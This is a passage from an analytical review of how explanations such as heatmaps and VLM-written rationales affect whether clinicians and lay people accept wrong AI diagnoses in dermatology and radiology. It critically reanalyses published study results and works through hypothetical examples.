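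In the radiographer studies, the errors and heatmaps both came from the classifiers themselves, so clinicians could encounter the same combinations in practice. A drawback of both studies is that no participant saw the predictions without a heatmap. The experiment still to be done for VLMs would show some clinicians a model's real errors with the highlights it produced, and show other clinicians the same errors without highlights.

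## Do medical training and the order of decisions protect against wrong advice?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that experiment, though it used skin disease classifiers instead of a VLM. The researchers showed people a classifier's own errors, some with a heatmap and some without. They recruited 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, so the results also bear on whether medical training protects people from wrong advice. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer from the start.

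*Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. The figures below come from the preprint, which includes the full statistical results. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary of the published version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures for lay people.

### Four ways to show the same prediction

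Each member of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They had first learned the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, from a short tutorial. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its real accuracy.

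All groups saw the classifier's prediction and its stated confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation.

The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI, wrote the explanations. The prompt included the classifier's label, right or wrong, and instructed GPT-4V to explain the reason for that diagnosis using only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer, so its explanations could be plausible, and even correct about the skin, but could match how the classifier actually worked only by chance.

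### What each explanation added for lay users

Lay users' accuracy rose from 69.7% unaided to 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change from the unaided answer, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

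There were only two possible answers, so a fall in accuracy on wrong predictions is an equal rise in the false acceptance rate, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Most of the harm came from the wrong prediction itself. The heatmap increased that harm by only 0.7 points and the benefit of a right prediction by 0.9 points. Chu and colleagues also found that heatmaps made little difference when people guessed ages.

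Written explanations added more, with 6.5 points of harm when the prediction was wrong and 4.8 points of benefit when it was right. These differences come from few judgements. If the participants who answered first were spread evenly across the types of explanation, each type had about 78 participants and about 156 judgements of wrong predictions, so a difference of 6.5 points is about ten judgements.

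Xu and colleagues also adjusted for age, gender and other differences between participants. In that analysis, written explanations lowered accuracy on wrong predictions by 6.2 points compared with showing the prediction alone (95% interval from 13.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher) and raised accuracy on right predictions by 5.1 points (from 2.4 lower to 12.6 higher). Neither effect is significant alone, but their sum of 11.3 points is (p = 0.032). This is fairly good evidence that written explanations made lay people follow the classifier more, and weaker evidence that they raised acceptance of wrong predictions in particular.

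The stronger claim, that acceptance rose more for wrong predictions (6.2 points) than for right ones (5.1 points), rests on a difference that could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues cite a related test as evidence that written explanations were more harmful when the AI was wrong. But that test measures the gap between right and wrong cases, which also widens when people gain more from right advice.

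Total accuracy still rose most with written explanations because the classifier was right five times out of six. At the rates in the table, written explanations would produce higher accuracy than the bare prediction whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. With AI help, people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma increase could be chance. That small average change could also combine melanomas that people caught because of the AI with others that they dismissed because of it.

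In one case, the classifier misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation supported this error by citing a mismatch between the two halves of the mole. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V's explanations rarely mentioned absent signs but often treated partial or unclear ones as evidence. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy.

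### Poor explanations did not warn lay users

Three dermatologists scored each heatmap, set of similar images and written explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for informativeness, meaning how much it could support a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues called an explanation high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both. The dermatologists agreed only moderately on the scores.

When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained 11.3 points more from written explanations than from heatmaps, and 9.3 points more than from similar images. These differences disappeared when the explanations were good. Lay people apparently followed the written explanations whether or not a dermatologist would have approved of them.

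When the prediction was wrong, people did 12.0 points worse with a high-quality written explanation than with a high-quality heatmap. With poor explanations, the difference was 4.6 points and not significant. This fits the "misleading" category that Kayser and colleagues described.

However, Xu and colleagues' heatmap results differ from those of Kayser and colleagues, whose clinicians caught more errors when the heatmap was poor. Xu and colleagues' coefficients imply that lay people did about 8.5 points worse on wrong predictions with a poor heatmap than with a good one. The difference could be due to chance or to the photographs, which were not the same for good and poor heatmaps. Still, nothing suggests that a poor heatmap alerted lay people to an error, perhaps because they could not tell that it was poor.

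Zewe reports in an MIT summary of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The closest result in the preprint is that lay people gained nearly 10 points more from right predictions when the written explanation was poor than when it was good. This measures reliance on right answers, not how convincing people found the explanations, so it is not evidence that explanations of wrong answers are more persuasive.

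### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

The primary care physicians had six years' experience on average. Their task was much harder than the lay participants' task, because they had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and the rest came from 30 other conditions. The AI was right in about 9.5 of every 12 cases.

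Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions changed their accuracy by at most 2.1 points, whatever explanation they saw, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors.

This conclusion is too strong because the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and so could not fall by more than 11.5 points, whereas lay people started near 70%. If the physicians who answered first were evenly spread across the types of explanation, about 19 of them saw each type, and together those 19 would have judged about 48 cases with wrong predictions. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have got only five or six of those cases right unaided, so they could not have lost more correct answers than that even if they had always followed the AI.

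In an open-ended task, accuracy also fails to capture some of the physicians' reliance on the AI. Suppose a physician wrongly thinks a rash is psoriasis, then switches to Lyme disease after the AI wrongly suggests it. The physician has accepted the AI's error, but accuracy does not change because both diagnoses are wrong. A proper false acceptance rate would account for how often physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI and how often they would have given it without the AI.

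Xu and colleagues gave the medical students the same task as the physicians to separate the effects of training and difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who never got a case right when the AI got it wrong. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential, and participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than those who knew less. Both differences were significant.

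But a participant can meet this definition without being influenced by the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right in 11.5% of cases would have about a 78% chance of missing two cases in a row, and would then count as deferential. Knowing more dermatology reduces that chance even if it has no effect on how much someone trusts the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%), because they may have been either easily swayed or just worse at recognising melanoma.

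Medical training did not fully protect the doctors and students who judged chest X-rays for Kayser and colleagues from wrong advice. They only had to say whether one named finding was present, so without advice they would be right more often than the physicians naming skin diseases, and wrong advice could turn more of their correct answers into errors.

There is better evidence that written explanations helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the correlation in those cases. It could be useful even if accuracy stays the same, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can ask for a second opinion.

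### Did physicians do best without an explanation?

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction, while the preprint emphasises that they were resilient to errors even with written explanations. The table shows how much physicians' accuracy rose with AI help, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the first diagnosis.

| Shown with the prediction | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
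|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 |

Zewe's statement holds for the average on the first diagnosis, but physicians with heatmaps did best when any of the three diagnoses could count. Physicians did 8.1 points better with the bare prediction than with the written explanation, but the interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation. The experiment therefore does not show which display is best for physicians.

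The two accounts are compatible because Zewe's ranking covers all cases, while the claim about resilience covers only wrong predictions. When the prediction was wrong, physicians with written explanations did 2.8 points better than physicians who saw only the prediction, but the interval ranges from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better, so this result is not evidence that the explanations themselves protected them. The preprint's abstract also says that experienced physicians benefited regardless of the AI's accuracy, although its results show no measurable benefit when the AI was wrong.

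When the AI's prediction was right, physicians did 10.0 points worse with written explanations than with the prediction alone, though this too could be chance. If written explanations did change physicians' behaviour, they seem to have made physicians less willing to follow the AI, the opposite of their effect on lay people.

The quality of the explanations had no clear effect on physicians when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, physicians with high-quality heatmaps did 60 points better than those with high-quality written explanations. This difference is not a sound basis for preferring heatmaps. It is implausibly large, and its interval runs from 29 to 91 points, so it probably comes from very few cases.

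Expertise may also affect how much people gain from highlights when the advice is right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) tested 223 physicians with and without expertise in radiology. Those without it benefited considerably from correct AI advice with marks on the image. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether they would also have been more easily misled by wrong advice.

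### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

An experiment with specialists seems at first to contradict the results for lay people. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. They read a short written description of each case, viewed at least one CT or MRI image, and typed their diagnosis.

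One group worked without AI. The other three got advice from GPT-4, which had seen both the images and the text, in one of three formats:

- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, and was right in 75% of cases.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The first was right in 65% of cases.
- The step-by-step output set out reasoning that led to one diagnosis, and was right in 80% of cases.

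Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The standard output raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the standard group.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot flawed advice. We can check this against the next table, which shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the differential format, the table uses the first diagnosis on the list.

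| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Standard | Differential | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice about as often as the standard output (30.4% and 30.6%). The longer reasoning apparently didn't make them accept more errors, but there is no sign that it made them accept fewer. They followed correct advice more often when it came with flawed step-by-step reasoning than with a flawed standard explanation. The step-by-step version also gave them one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases. These differences could explain much of its advantage even if radiologists were no better at catching errors.

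Other analyses by Spitzer and colleagues gave mixed evidence on how much the format itself mattered. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. On those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the differential group 95.8%. Those cases were also easier (radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right), which left less room for any format to help.

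The gain from step-by-step reasoning over no AI fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's output and the radiologist's answer. Adjusting for time may remove part of the real benefit, because the reasoning may work by making radiologists think for longer.

Radiologists seem to have been worst at catching errors when shown a list of five diagnoses, following wrong advice 63% or 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. However, the wrong advice was on different cases in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. Some radiologists might also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

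### Why written reasons helped one group and harmed another

Part of the contradiction comes from comparing different measures. The 12.2-point gain for radiologists is an average over right and wrong advice, compared with no AI. By that measure, lay people in the skin experiment also gained most from written explanations, at 7.7 points. The harm appears only when wrong predictions are considered separately. The difference in measures doesn't explain why written explanations seem to have made lay people more likely to accept errors, while step-by-step reasons left radiologists about as likely to accept them as the standard output did.

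How the explanations were generated may have mattered. The radiologists saw GPT-4's reasoning for its own diagnosis, and every wrong step-by-step diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, so there was an error for an expert to find. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V had to generate a justification for whatever label the classifier supplied, and it could often do so by describing features that were actually in the image.

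The radiologists could also check the reasons against more evidence than the lay people could. The case descriptions often stated the main findings, such as a mass behind the eye or deposits in the liver. Much of the reasoning discussed those findings, so a radiologist could check it against both the description and years of experience. The lay people had a photograph and a short lesson on melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanations used the same warning signs the lesson had taught. Xu says in the Columbia summary that for a less experienced user, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

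No experiment has separated these two causes. Separating them would require giving lay people and specialists the same cases, with some explanations written before the diagnosis and others written afterwards to justify it. The radiology experiment also had no condition completely without explanations, because some standard outputs included short reasons. It shows that long reasoning did no more harm than brief advice, but not whether a diagnosis alone would have led to fewer errors.

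### Seeing the AI's answer first

People might be able to protect themselves from wrong advice by answering before they see the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to one of two orders. In the human-first order, people answered unaided, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. In the AI-first order, they answered with the prediction visible, then reconsidered with it hidden.

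Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. Among those who answered first, lay people were 0.5 points more accurate (95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 2.6 points higher) and physicians were 2.0 points less accurate (from 9.1 lower to 5.0 higher). But the AI was usually right, so these averages could hide a difference on the few wrong predictions.

Xu and colleagues therefore compared the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, it was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in the AI-first order, but the differences were not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. This increase amounts to only three or four people, because each combination of order and explanation had about 19 physicians. The preprint reports no significant effect of order on physicians' deference.

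The preprint's abstract nevertheless says that seeing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the advice was wrong. Columbia DBMI says that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer". The results point in that direction but are too uncertain to support such firm statements, especially about physicians.

Answering first is not enough to protect lay people. Only the human-first participants had given an unaided answer, so the falls of 14.6 to 21.1 points on wrong predictions occurred among people who had already chosen an answer. Order also made little difference in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues.

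Showing advice late may also make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. If people who have already decided ignore most advice, they will reject right suggestions along with wrong ones. That did not seem to happen in the skin experiment, where physicians who answered first still improved greatly after seeing the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians answer first. In their experiment, this order did not clearly reduce final accuracy, but it is uncertain whether it prevented any errors.

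## Why can an explanation look convincing when the answer is wrong?

Answering before seeing the AI's answer gives a clinician an opinion to compare with it, but doesn't make a misleading explanation easier to recognise. An explanation can look convincing beside a wrong answer because of how the model works, how software produces the explanation, or how people read it. The same explanation can also change people's minds more when the answer is wrong, for an arithmetical reason. Researchers have demonstrated some of these causes in models but have tested few of them on people.

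### The right region and the wrong answer

A highlight on the right part of an image suggests that the model understood what was there. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs' attention with boxes people had drawn around the evidence for each answer, such as a line of text on a receipt. The early layers attended mostly to the words of the question. Deeper layers attended more to the image and concentrated on a few patches, usually the ones with the evidence.

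The table shows how well attention picked out the evidence. Each figure is the chance that a random patch inside the box got more attention than a random patch outside it, so 50% is no better than guessing. For the last column, Liu and colleagues used only the best tenth of the layers, which they chose with 100 examples, and smoothed the resulting map.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers | Best layers, smoothed |
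|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 68.2% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| LLaVA 13B | 73.1% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.4% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 51.3% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma3 4B | 56.5% | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 55.4% | 68.1% | 81.2% |

Liu and colleagues found that deep layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. In one such error, the model connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text. They suggest that word associations can override the image because the language part of a vision-language model is much larger than the part that processes images. They base this explanation on earlier research and do not test it.

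To test whether models fail to use evidence they have attended to, the experiments darkened the rest of the image and repeated the question. The share of answers that matched exactly rose by 4.6 to 6.5 points for the Qwen and Gemma models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained 11.1 points, but its highlights came from a Qwen model, so the gain is little evidence of what LLaVA itself had attended to. The new prompt also told the models to use only words from the picture, which could have produced more exact matches without any darkening. The experiments therefore establish that a model can attend to the right region and answer wrongly, but the reason is less certain. The tests also concentrated on reading text in images. In the audits of chest X-rays, attention mostly missed the areas radiologists had boxed.

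Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs are more likely to be right when their attention maps are tidy (*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*). They gave three older VLMs 3,090 questions, most of them about counting, positions or whether an object was present. For each answer, they counted the separate clusters of attention and measured how widely attention spread over the image. Both measures had correlations with accuracy close to zero: 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for the spread (−0.047 to 0.024).

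Both measures describe the shape of the map but not where it falls on the image, so a sharp spot on the wrong object would score as well as one on the right object. The result means users should not read a sharp heatmap as a sign of a right answer, but it doesn't show that location is irrelevant. Attention also contained some information about errors, since a neural network given 18,432 attention values for each answer could tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with a score of 0.725 where 0.5 is chance. A person looking at a single heatmap can't see most of those values.

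Mann and colleagues describe a photograph of a dog on a surfboard, with its red collar clearly visible. PaliGemma's attention formed one compact cluster on the dog, but the model answered that the dog had no collar. In another of their examples, a model attended to three separate areas in a picture of three baseball players but answered "four", with 92% confidence.

Mann and colleagues found that attention was tightly focused on the relevant objects in 15% of the failures they examined. They do not report the same figure for correct answers, so this doesn't show that focused attention maps are more common with wrong answers. A scattered map didn't prove that an answer was wrong, because 22% of correct answers also had one. Many of those answers were about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

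The text of an explanation can also be wrong even when the model's attention is on the right object. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLMs on pairs of photographs that were identical except that some objects had changed colour, moved or disappeared. In some examples, attention fell on the changed object but the model's reasoning misdescribed it. A highlight made from that attention would mark the right object and so make the false description more believable.

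The best model, GLM-4.5V, noticed that the images differed in 92.5% of pairs with several changes, but scored only 58.3% for how well its reasoning matched the visual evidence. The gap between these scores exaggerates the problem, because the model only had to notice one of up to five changes to be counted as correct on the first. Lv and colleagues call the second score "faithfulness", but it compares the reasoning with the images, so it is closer to a measure of explanation correctness. In some errors, the model attended to the right area but described it falsely, though the paper doesn't count how many. In others, it barely attended to the changed area. Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the images declined as its reasoning went on, which may be one reason long explanations stop matching what the images show.

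### One highlight can fit several answers

A highlight shows where the model found something, but not what it found. The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues covered six findings, including pneumonia, atelectasis and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). All three can make part of a lung look whiter on an X-ray, so a heatmap over the lower right lung could fit any of them. The heatmaps were also coarse, because the classifier behind them reduced each X-ray to a 7 × 7 grid, with each cell covering about 2% of the image.

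Yes-or-no questions make this worse, because the same highlighted region can support opposite answers. A highlight on a dog's neck fits "the dog has a collar" and "the dog has no collar" equally well. On a scan, a highlight could mean that the model found a nodule there or that it found none.

Older image classifiers show the same ambiguity. *Uncertainty in AI* (2023) describes a classifier that labeled a chainsaw as a padlock. The saliency map mostly highlighted the chainsaw's engine, so it marked the right object even though the label was wrong. The heatmap method in *Heat and Blur* (2020) produced almost identical maps for different labels of the same image. The map stayed on the main object even after tiny, deliberate changes to the image made the classifier choose a wrong label. This method is more prone to the problem than most because it ignores whether a pixel counts for or against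 a label.

Some explanation maps look meaningful for a reason unrelated to what the model learned. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* warns that these maps often act as edge detectors, tracing the outlines of whatever is in the picture. Doctors check a mole's border for signs of melanoma, so a map that traces the border can look like medical reasoning. In that study's experiment, however, most of the techniques failed to pick out the borders.

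It is easy to show with a model that one highlight can fit several labels, but there is less evidence that this misleads people. The closest result comes from Kim and colleagues, whose participants rarely found the right bird species among four heatmaps when the classifier was wrong. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology*, a guide for clinicians, recommends using saliency maps only as a sanity check on location.

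### Explanations made for the chosen label

Software usually computes a heatmap for only the label that the model chose. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM, also leave out anything that counts against that label. In an invented example, a classifier suggests pneumonia. A hazy patch contributes +3 to the score for pneumonia, a rib contributes +1, and a sharp, healthy-looking lung border contributes −2. The heatmap shows 3, 1 and 0, so the border looks the same as the empty background even though it counted against pneumonia.

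*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) illustrates this with heatmaps that explain the labels "3" and "9" for the same image of a digit. One method showed evidence for and against each label. Another discarded the negative evidence, so its map for "9" could not show the evidence against that label. A user who sees only the map for the predicted label has even less information, because a map for the second-ranked label might look just as convincing.

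A saliency map for a wrong label can make the error look reasonable. *Poly-CAM* (2022) examined mistakes in which the wrong label did not resemble the right one or match anything else in the image. In one case, hiding everything outside the highlighted area made it possible to see the "strawberry" that the classifier had detected. This helps a developer trying to understand a known error, but a user who doesn't know the label is wrong might take the same highlight as confirmation.

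Written explanations can have the same bias, as when the X-ray model wrote a justification for whatever finding it had predicted. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to explain the decisions of a separate classifier. The language model learned from human-written reasons, and was also trained so that a second classifier could recover the first classifier's label from its output. The aim was to make the explanations faithful, but when the first classifier is wrong, the training still favours text that points to the wrong label and sounds like a person's reason for it.

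Developers design these explanations to start from the chosen label, but the effect on users is less certain. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, lay people seem to have accepted more errors when GPT-4V justified the classifier's label, which is consistent with one-sided explanations making wrong answers more convincing. But no group saw an explanation that also gave the evidence against the label, so the experiment cannot show how much one-sidedness contributed.

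### Looking for confirmation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The review *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that people have to work out for themselves what a saliency map means, and that they tend to choose a meaning that confirms their beliefs. This is plausible, especially since the same highlighted region can fit several answers, but it is the review's argument rather than an experimental result.

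Kim and colleagues attribute their participants' acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, but people who had not seen the name of the predicted species had little prior belief to confirm.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) tested confirmation bias more directly in a pathology experiment. Practitioners made estimates on their own and with AI advice. When a practitioner and the AI made similar wrong estimates, the practitioner's final answer tended to stay close to the AI's. Further analysis suggested that practitioners gave extra weight to advice that agreed with their own estimates.

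It can be reasonable to give weight to a second opinion that agrees with one's own, provided the two are independent. But the same feature of the image may have misled both the practitioner and the AI, and highlighting that feature could make the error more convincing. For example, a clinician who has mistaken the shadow of a rib for a nodule might see a heatmap over that shadow and feel sure of the diagnosis. The pathology experiment tested advice, though, so it does not show what an explanation would add.

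Xu and colleagues found no clear difference between people who saw the AI's answer first and people who gave their own answer first. Seeing the AI's answer first might be expected to worsen confirmation bias, so this is weak evidence against the bias. It is weak because both groups had seen the AI's answer by the time they read its explanation, and could have read the explanation with that answer in mind.

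Users can resist confirmation bias if the explanation lets them check the answer. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, which found that most explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI unless they helped people verify the answer. If a VLM highlights a street sign it has read, the user can read the sign too. A highlight on a hazy part of a lung shows the user where to look, but the user still has to decide what the haze is.

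### Why the same push can favour wrong answers

Even if people found explanations of right and wrong answers equally convincing, their belief in wrong answers could rise more. Imagine a user who treats any highlight as doubling the odds that the answer is right. If the user's belief before seeing the highlight is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and doubling them gives a new belief of

p′ = 2p / (1 + p)

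The rise in belief is therefore

p′ − p = p(1 − p) / (1 + p)

| Answer | Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 9:1 | 18:1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| Wrong | 40% | 2:3 | 4:3 | 57.1% | 17.1 |
| Obviously wrong | 5% | 1:19 | 2:19 | 9.5% | 4.5 |

The highlight has the same effect on the odds each time, but it raises belief in the wrong answer by more than three times as many percentage points as it raises belief in the right one. Belief in the right answer is already near 100% and has little room to grow. The rise is largest when belief starts at about 41%, which is close to where belief in the wrong answer starts in this example. An obviously wrong answer gains little because doubling a very small chance still leaves a small chance.

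The effect on decisions can be larger still. If this user accepts any answer that seems more likely than not, the highlight leads them to accept the wrong answer, which they would otherwise have rejected. They would have accepted the right answer anyway. An experiment that counted only accepted answers would find that the highlight increased acceptance of the wrong answer but not of the right one.

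Hard images make this pattern more likely. A blurred or ambiguous image can mislead a VLM and also leave people unsure, so people's belief in many wrong answers starts in the middle range, where an explanation shifts it most. But an explanation would raise belief in a right answer about an equally hard image just as much. If that belief started at 40%, it would also rise to 57.1%.

Models don't always struggle with the cases that people find hard. Lv and colleagues asked VLMs whether two images were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 5.0% of easy cases and 22.8% of hard ones, where the differences between the images were smaller. The rate also rose for Claude-4.5-Haiku, from 16.5% to 37.5%, but it fell for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 19.0% to 11.4%. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a model's errors overlap with users' doubts separately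 for each model.

Doubling the odds would also be a mistake if every answer came with a highlight. By Bayes' rule, the evidence should change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(highlight | answer right) / P(highlight | answer wrong)

If the system always adds a highlight, the highlight appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so its presence should not change a user's estimate of the odds that the answer is right. Only something about the highlight that differs between right and wrong answers, such as where it falls, can justify a change.

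The arithmetic is certain, but whether people respond to highlights this way is an assumption. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct output from incorrect. Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind in their word experiment. Neither source shows that the ceiling effect explains the results for images.

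### When a highlight gives the error away

A highlight in an absurd place should warn the user that the model may be wrong. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes saliency maps as best suited to giving this kind of warning, and cites COVID-19 detection models that turned out to use parts of chest X-rays outside the lungs. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples and pen marks among the things that heatmaps may highlight, and a clinician who saw a staple highlighted would have good reason to recheck the image.

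Some errors do come with odd saliency maps. In *Towards Generalization in Subitizing with Neuro-Symbolic Loss using Holographic Reduced Representations* (2023), when one type of network miscounted objects in simple images, its saliency map often showed a false "bridge" between separate objects. Kayser and colleagues found that clinicians can use such clues, since poor heatmaps helped them reject wrong advice.

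Saliency maps for right and wrong answers often look alike. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) compared average maps for a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. The averages differed clearly on artificial images, but not in any obvious way on real ones, including X-rays. Averaging could have hidden individual maps that would look odd to a user.

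A highlight in an absurd place does not prove that the answer is wrong. The COVID-19 models relied partly on a marker showing that a technician had taken the X-ray with a portable machine. Hospitals tend to use these machines for sicker patients, so a model that uses the marker may often predict a bad outcome correctly. The heatmap would show that the model's method is bad, but a clinician who took it as proof of a wrong answer would reject some correct predictions.

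Whether highlights make people believe wrong answers more or less therefore depends on how many errors come with a sensible-looking highlight. Suppose the user from the earlier example doubles the odds for a sensible highlight but halves them for an absurd one. Belief in a wrong answer then goes from 40% to either 57.1% or 25%. If s is the share of wrong answers with sensible highlights, the average belief in wrong answers is

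57.1s + 25(1 − s)

in per cent. This equals the original 40% when s is about 0.47. If 70% of errors have sensible highlights, average belief in wrong answers rises to 47.5%. If only 20% do, it falls to 31.4%. The same user can thus seem misled by highlights in one experiment and protected by them in another, simply because the researchers chose different errors.

Wrong answers could also come with convincing highlights more often as developers improve their highlights. Gong and colleagues trained a VLM to place its highlights where people had drawn boxes. Such training may remove absurd highlights from wrong answers as well as right ones. If it does so without also preventing the errors, users will lose one way to notice them.

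## Do higher faithfulness scores go with better-placed trust?

A highlight on something clearly irrelevant can warn users of an error, and a faithful method should preserve that warning because it marks whatever the model used. But faithfulness scores measure only how well an explanation matches the model, not whether the answer is correct. The deletion test, for example, works the same way for right and wrong answers. Faithful highlights can therefore expose some errors and make others more believable.

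### Two wrong readings of a chest X-ray

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, it often shows as a thin line near the top of the lung, where the lung has pulled away. Doctors may treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays with a pneumothorax therefore also show a drain, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the air.

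In a hypothetical example, a VLM wrongly reports a pneumothorax in two patients. The first has recovered from a pneumothorax but still has a chest drain in place, and the model relied on the drain. The second never had a pneumothorax, but a fold of skin left a thin line near the top of the lung, which the model mistook for the lung's edge. Hiding the drain in the first image lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.90 to 0.15, and so does hiding the top of the lung in the second. Maps that mark those two places would get similar faithfulness scores, but a clinician would react to them very differently.

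| What misled the model | A faithful map marks | Likely reaction | An unfaithful map might mark | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | The tube | Doubts the answer | The top of the lung | Accepts the answer |
| Skin fold | The top of the lung | Accepts the answer | The shoulder | Doubts the answer, by luck |

Suppose clinicians accept 20% of wrong answers when the map highlights a tube or a shoulder, and 60% when it highlights the top of the lung. A faithful map highlights the tube when a drain caused the error and the top of the lung when a skin fold did. If drains cause 70 of 100 errors and skin folds cause 30, clinicians with faithful maps accept 14 + 18 = 32 errors. If drains cause only 30 and skin folds cause 70, they accept 6 + 42 = 48. A map that always highlighted the top of the lung would lead them to accept 60 in both cases. A map that always highlighted the shoulder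 would lead them to accept only 20, but they would also reject many right answers. Clinicians therefore accept fewer errors with faithful maps than with maps that always look sensible, but how many fewer depends on what causes the model's errors.

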